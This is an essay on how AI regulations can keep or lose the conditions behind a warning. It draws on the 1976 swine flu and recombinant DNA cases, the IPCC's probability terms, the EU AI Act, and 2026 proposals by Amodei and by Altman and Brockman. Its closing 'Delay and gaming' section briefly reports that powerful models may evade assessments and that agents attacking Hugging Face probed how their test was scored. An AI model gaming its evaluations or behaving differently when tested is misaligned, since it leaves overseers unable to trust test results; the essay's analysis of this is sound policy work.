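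Amodei's description of China may also make it harder to win public support at home for such cooperation. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times by a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against common threats. The adviser concedes that the study did not cover political leaders, who would do the negotiating.

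### The talks of autumn 2026

U.S. and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as "candid, in-depth and constructive." A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said a meeting would take place by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agenda covered benefits as well as risks.

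In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

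Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said that humans "should" always be involved in military decisions, which Rediff's headline, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), presents as a prediction. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions, which leaves minor ones open to argument. Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent confirmed that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

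These talks are evidence against the claim that China won't discuss the danger, but they are weak evidence about its plans, since a government can negotiate and race at the same time, as the United States is doing. The incident channel could still make a race less dangerous, because without it a government might mistake an attack by runaway agents for an attack by the other country. Shared testing methods could lower the risk of each side's own programme. But the announced terms don't limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other's projects, so each government still has to guess at q.

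## How rules keep or lose the conditions of the warning behind them

The Manhattan Project's orders did not include the condition about a German bomb, so the officials who ran the project could continue without explaining why. A government that wants to keep a warning's conditions has to write them into the rule or programme, where someone will have to check them.

Two American decisions of 1976 differed in whether they kept the conditions of the warnings behind them. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. In June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, issued rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists had warned of possible epidemics in both cases, and neither epidemic came.

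### The swine flu decision

Buying a vaccine was a defensible gamble on the figures available that spring, but officials went further and promised everyone an injection. The next administration's health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out how that had happened. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) draws on official files and interviews with the people involved.

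The recruit who died at Fort Dix had refused to go to hospital and gone on an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus on 12 February. Antibody tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, so it could clearly pass from person to person. But by early March investigators had found no such spread anywhere else, including in nearby towns, at other army bases and abroad.

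The evidence barely changed over the next two weeks, but the descriptions of it did:

| Date in March 1976 | Who | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most members of the CDC's vaccine committee, privately | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 | David Sencer, head of the CDC, in a memo meant for the White House | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, from a strain related to that of 1918 |
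| 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", according to projections |
| 24 | President Ford, in public | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic, though nobody knows how serious |

The committee members told Neustadt and Fineberg their odds of a pandemic only afterwards. They did not share them at the meeting because the numbers were personal judgments, not science. A repeat of 1918 also required the virus to be very deadly, which few of them expected. Someone who gave a pandemic and a very deadly virus a 2% chance each would put the chance of both at 0.04%, or one in 2,500. At 20% each, it would be 4%.

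Mathews asked how probable a pandemic was. An official answered "unknown", which he took to mean more than zero, and he considered that "enough for action if you know in time". If Mathews and Ford had heard "probably not, but perhaps one chance in ten", they might well have bought the vaccine anyway, but they would have had more reason to plan for the likelier case of no pandemic.

Russell Alexander, the committee member who had suggested storing the vaccine, asked when the government would switch to doing that. A New York Times reporter who was there remembered that Alexander asked seriously and nobody answered. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, had already discussed storage with his staff and dropped the idea. They had a good objection, which was that a vaccine takes about two weeks to produce immunity, while flu makes people ill within days and can cross the country by plane. Two health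 officials had a more political worry, that after a pandemic people would accuse the government of having put a life-saving vaccine in the refrigerator.

Neither argument ruled out a later decision. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the military whether it could vaccinate the country in two to four weeks. If it could, storing the vaccine might have been practical, but nobody followed up. Only the manufacturers had an urgent deadline, because they needed to order eggs in which to grow the vaccine. Sencer's memo combined production, planning, injection and monitoring into one "go or no go" choice, so all four had to be decided by the egg deadline. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, recalled thinking "why decide twice?" and preferring to commit to everything at once.

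On 24 March Ford called scientists to the White House and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to wait in the Oval Office in case anyone wanted to raise doubts in private. One expert later regretted keeping quiet. Alexander wasn't there, because the aide who drew up the invitation list didn't know him and nobody else proposed him.

Ford acknowledged the uncertainty in his announcement that afternoon and included an "unless". But he asked Congress to pay for vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States", with no provision for the virus failing to appear. Listeners could learn something about the danger from his hedges, but not when the programme might stop.

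Vaccination began late, on 1 October, because of problems with liability insurance and children's doses. By then the Southern Hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak of swine flu. That evidence could have triggered a switch to storing the vaccine, but no official was required to act on it. The programme reached more than 40 million people before officials stopped it on 16 December because of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The CDC now estimates that the vaccine caused about one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That risk would have been trivial in a pandemic like that of 1918, but it was hard to justify without one.

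The habit of bundling decisions also affected the response when an ordinary strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977. The vaccine against it existed only in a mixture with the swine flu vaccine, so Califano, less than two weeks into his job, had to release both vaccines or neither. He released the mixture for people at high risk.

Neustadt and Fineberg list "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's main features. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, they also discuss the one major recommendation of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which was that officials who must decide on limited scientific evidence should set points in advance at which they will formally reassess the decision. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later turned this into advice for anyone making a decision, which they called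 "Alexander's question": what new facts, by what date, would change your mind?

### Recombinant DNA

In his introduction to the flu study, Califano mentioned recombinant DNA research as another subject on which he would have to weigh speculative science. Scientists had learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied it. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Other researchers worried that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

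In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science and Nature. They admitted that the risk was potential and that they had little data. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the NIH to organise the evaluation and write guidelines.

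The letter contained most of what a mandate needs. It specified who should stop, what they should stop doing, what they should find out in the meantime, and how the halt would end. As far as anyone knows, the people it addressed complied.

About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment's precautions matched its estimated risk. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold and called for continual reassessment because they couldn't foresee every use of the technique.

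The NIH turned this into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976. It set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed laboratory where workers showered before leaving. A separate scale covered biological containment, which relied on bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. At the second level, no more than one in 100 million cells was supposed to pass on the inserted DNA in the wild. Researchers who used safer bacteria could sometimes work in a less secure laboratory.

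The authors knew that the estimates behind these levels were partly guesswork. But because the rules treated experiments separately, officials could correct one estimate without abandoning the whole system. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not cause an epidemic, even with foreign DNA in it. NIH researchers then tried to bring about one of the feared accidents by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving these to mice. The mice almost never became infected. The NIH relaxed the rules in stages from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment.

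The historian Susan Wright argued that the NIH relaxed the rules partly because of competition and commercial interest, though the change is usually described as a success for evidence. She also found that reports of the 1977 meeting emphasised the agreement that the laboratory strain wouldn't cause epidemics and neglected other hazards participants had discussed, such as those to laboratory workers. If she is right, the reports left out the limits of a reassuring finding, as also happens with frightening ones.

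### What differed besides the drafting

The wording of the rules explains only part of the difference. Ford had about two weeks to decide because of the eggs needed to make the vaccine, while the biologists could wait months with little harm to anyone but themselves. An injection also can't be undone, whereas a laboratory can stop following a rule that proves unnecessary.

The biologists could also test their fears on mice, whereas officials could learn whether swine flu would spread only by waiting, and by then it might be too late. The NIH had to persuade a fairly small number of laboratories, most of which depended on its grants, while Ford needed the cooperation of drug companies, insurers and 50 states, and about 200 million people had to agree to be vaccinated.

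Luck also affects how these decisions look in hindsight. If the virus had returned in the autumn, historians might now praise Ford for acting early, and if engineered bacteria had escaped from a laboratory in 1979, the scientists at Asilomar would look complacent. Alexander's question would have been sensible in either case, but we can't tell how useful it was from two programmes that both ended without an epidemic.

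Asilomar also had a serious defect that better drafting couldn't fix. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. They chose questions they knew how to answer, and people who would live near the laboratories had no say in the choice.

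In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The city appointed a board of residents, most with no scientific training. After months of study, the board recommended letting the work proceed under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. Outsiders could handle conditional questions, and they had a better claim to decide how much risk Cambridge should accept.

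The swine flu programme had much the same defect. Ford's aides invited no members of Congress to the March meeting, partly because they thought sharing the decision with the opposition would look weak. Kennedy, who chaired the relevant Senate subcommittee, was again left out.

### Words that carry a probability

An official can't write a condition into a rule if it has disappeared from the briefing. The IPCC tries to prevent this with a fixed vocabulary. Its authors may use certain words only for certain probabilities:

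| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Sencer's phrase "strong possibility" isn't a term on either scale. The vaccine committee's private odds of 2% to 20% would have been "unlikely" on the first scale and presumably "low confidence" on the second.

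A vague phrase can hide disagreement even among the people who approved it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers often misjudge the probabilities that the IPCC's terms stand for. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues had volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities that the authors meant. The volunteers' estimates were too close to 50%, even when they could look up the official definitions. They read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. A larger study by Budescu and others in 2014 found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

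A reader who takes every phrase about likelihood to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended will underestimate a well-established danger, such as further warming, and overestimate a remote one. Anyone who describes an improbable catastrophe without giving a number should therefore expect the audience to think it more likely than the speaker does.

Budescu proposed printing the range next to the term each time, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". In both studies this brought readers closer to the intended meaning, though many still missed it. The participants were ordinary people, so the experiments are indirect evidence about ministers and their staff. And a number helps only if the expert has some basis for it. With the confidence scale, an expert on AI can at least give a probability and admit in the same sentence that it is mostly a guess.

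### Thresholds and the power to move them

A threshold turns a warning's condition into something an official can check. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, above which a developer has extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

The computing threshold is only a proxy for danger, and the Act provides several ways to correct it. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. The Commission can place a model below the threshold under the same duties, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

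The EU may well need that power. When negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023, it covered hardly any models besides GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had counted more than 30 covered models, though nobody had decided that they were all as worrying as GPT-4 had been.

Amodei doubts that computing power is the right trigger. According to NDTV Profit, he wrote in September that limits on computing would probably be easier to get around than tests of how a model behaves. For example, a small model that learns from a large one's answers can do much of the same work with a fraction of the operations. But a regulator can add up the operations before a company has trained the model, when there is nothing yet to run a behavioural test on. Legislators could sensibly use computing power to decide which models need testing, and use the test results to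 decide what happens next.

### Review clauses

A power to amend a rule is of little use if nobody has to consider using it. A review clause creates that obligation, and its strictest form, a sunset clause, ends the rule unless legislators renew it.

California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to assess every year, starting in 2027, whether the law's definitions of frontier models and large developers are still right. The department can only recommend changes, so the definitions stay the same unless legislators act.

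The legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker want Congress to use sunset clauses more often when it gives agencies broad powers. They worry about officials using laws long after Congress passed them, as when regulators applied a 1934 communications law to the internet. (Biden's use of a Korean War statute to demand reports on AI is a newer case.) *Prof. Richard Pierce Responds to "Delegation and Time"* (Adler 2020) reproduces a reply by the law professor Richard Pierce, who accepts the problem but doesn't believe that sunset clauses would get Congress to solve it.

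American surveillance law offers some support to both sides. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave investigators new powers, many of which were due to expire in 2005. Congress made most of those permanent in 2006. Another expiry date forced a vote in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that practice. In 2020 the House, the Senate and President Trump couldn't agree on a renewal, so the remaining powers lapsed. Of the three deadlines, only the one in 2015 led to real reconsideration, when the public had new evidence and was angry about it.

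An AI safety law could run into the same trouble. If it expired during a deadlock, companies would be free of it for reasons unrelated to the danger. A legislature can reduce that risk by making the expiry depend on a finding by a named body, so that the law stays in force until that body has reviewed the evidence.

### Promises by companies

In an "if-then commitment", a company promises to take certain precautions if its models reach certain capabilities. For instance, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company will protect it from theft and block dangerous questions before releasing it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following year, 16 companies promised to write their own.

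Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends these promises although he calls many of them vague and thinly justified. He compares them to the first version of an app, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. Ordinary risk management, such as that of nuclear power, rests on long research, and he thinks AI could need decades to reach that stage. He suggests that critics pay less attention to rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company himself.)

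The commitments have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft and misuse. The company hadn't established that the model could help people make weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, and under its policy that was enough to require the safeguards, despite their expense.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

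Anthropic did this by adding a condition, which shows that conditions can weaken a promise as easily as they can make it accurate:

| Are the safeguards adequate? | Does Anthropic have a significant lead? | Promise of 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | Continue | Continue |
| No | Yes | Pause | Pause |
| No | No | Pause | No promise to pause |

The bottom row matters most, because a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race. Anthropic's argument is still serious. If the company stops alone while less careful rivals carry on, it may lose influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But the NIH relaxed its rules partly because experiments had made the hazard look smaller, whereas Anthropic relaxed its promise although nothing had shown that inadequate safeguards were less dangerous than it had thought. Karnofsky's test, which rewards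 frequent revision, can't distinguish between these reasons for changing a policy.

Anthropic still delayed its next model that autumn, after the revision. A company can pause without having promised to, but without a promise the public can't be sure that it will.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

As drafts of a rule, Amodei's essay and the one by Altman and Brockman are at very different stages:

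| Proposal | What triggers it | Who judges | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legal waiting period | A frontier model much more capable than those before it | An agency, at least on whether to extend the wait | 60 to 90 days pass, unless the agency extends it |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | The company finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | 14 days pass |
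| Amodei's safety thresholds | A model reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security | A qualified agency | The developer meets the standard |
| Altman and Brockman's moving limits | AI reaches a set level of capability relative to people | "Society", with no body named | Developers demonstrate safeguards, and the limit rises |

Amodei calls his version "an early outline" and lists five principles. Besides the waiting period and the thresholds, he wants compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits by the government or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators inside the companies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could also block training and internal use, under clear procedures, if a model posed an unacceptable risk to society. That goes well beyond a check before release, which would miss a company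 that did the research he worries about with a model it never sold.

The waiting period would give people time to study a new model before a company used it to improve the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt.

One advantage of a fixed wait over Ford's programme is that it has little effect if the warning turns out to be wrong. As long as companies need months to develop each model, a 60-day pause is a nuisance. But in the example from September's paper on the intelligence explosion, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks. If new models arrived at that speed, the same pause would slow development severely. The rule would become stricter without anyone having to announce that the explosion had begun.

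The length of the wait between generations matters a great deal for this purpose. If training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once full self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half.

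The 60-day wait also limits how often a company can improve its models, but not how much it can improve them each time. A developer limited to six improvements a year has a reason to make each one as large as it can, which could leave evaluators with a less familiar system to understand in the same 60 days.

The wait ends on day 90 even if evaluators haven't understood the model. Research then resumes unless an agency steps in, so the agency needs enough staff and evidence to act in time. Amodei could have reversed this default by having the wait continue until an evaluator signs off. Companies would dislike that, with some justification, because a slow or hostile evaluator could then stop them indefinitely.

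His thresholds depend on evidence, since a developer could proceed once its safeguards matched its model's abilities. But Diario TI points out that he gives no values for them and leaves the choice to an agency. This is reasonable in an outline, but nobody can yet use it to determine whether a particular model would pass.

Altman and Brockman propose limits that rise as safeguards improve. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" and warned that "the details will matter a lot". OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It favours measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

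Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words (strictly, tokens) that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and predicting difficult text well requires knowledge. But the result depends on which text the testers use and how they divide it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. Further training or better tools can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer.

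The word "relative" is also ambiguous. The limit on AI would rise "as human capabilities grow", and people can already do more with AI's help. If those abilities count, a more capable model raises the limit on the next one. OpenAI would need to specify whether it means people with or without their tools. Its two reasons for moving the limits, growing confidence and growing human ability, are both reasons to raise them. A regulator would want to know what happens if a failed test or a serious incident reduces confidence.

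Business Standard finds no agreed measure of how far AI may exceed people before restrictions apply, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't require anyone in particular to supply either, but Amodei assigns part of the work to an agency.

He also makes a conditional promise in his essay. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise depends on what people at Anthropic believe, and he doesn't describe any finding that would change their minds, so Alexander's question would be a good one to ask him.

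### Delay and gaming

People who want a rule quickly often distrust conditions, because an opponent can always ask for more evidence, as the tobacco companies did for decades. People can also use a condition to prolong a ban. The 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree, so anyone who wants to keep the ban can go on disagreeing.

Waiting for a trigger can also be dangerous. Sencer's staff had a point that a disease can spread faster than people become immune, so a store of vaccine is useful only if officials notice an outbreak early and have clinics ready. The trigger therefore has to come well before the harm, and the same is true for AI. A rule that takes effect only once a model has been shown to escape control would have a precise condition but would come too late to be useful. Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, took effect while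 the company was still unsure whether the condition had been met.

Companies can also satisfy a condition without serving its purpose. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and lower their emissions during it. On the road, some of them produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Because the limit was clear, the engineers knew what result the cars had to produce in the test.

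Mowshowitz expects something similar of compulsory risk reports. He values the reports that companies publish now, which often include embarrassing details, but he can't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy for its own use. He hopes evaluators inside the companies will help, though he thinks they are getting less than the employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

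The waiting period would also need policing. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Even honest people would find the distinction hard to draw, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research. A company could also divide a large advance into several small ones, none of them "much more capable" than the last, or start using a model shortly before declaring its training finished. Outsiders could not detect this from a press release, but an evaluator with access to the company's computing records could catch some of it.

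An AI system may itself cheat on the tests it is given. NDTV Profit reports Amodei's concern that powerful models may evade assessments, and METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. A threshold that depends on test results is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the model didn't change its behavior because it was being tested.

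Unconditional rules can still be gamed. Under the Sanders bill, companies would have a strong incentive to build systems that fall just outside its definition of superintelligence. Legislators can address delay, however, by specifying what happens if nobody makes a decision. The biologists' experiments stayed on hold until they met at Asilomar, while the vaccinations continued until someone stopped them. Under Amodei's proposal, the research can resume if the agency does nothing for 90 days.
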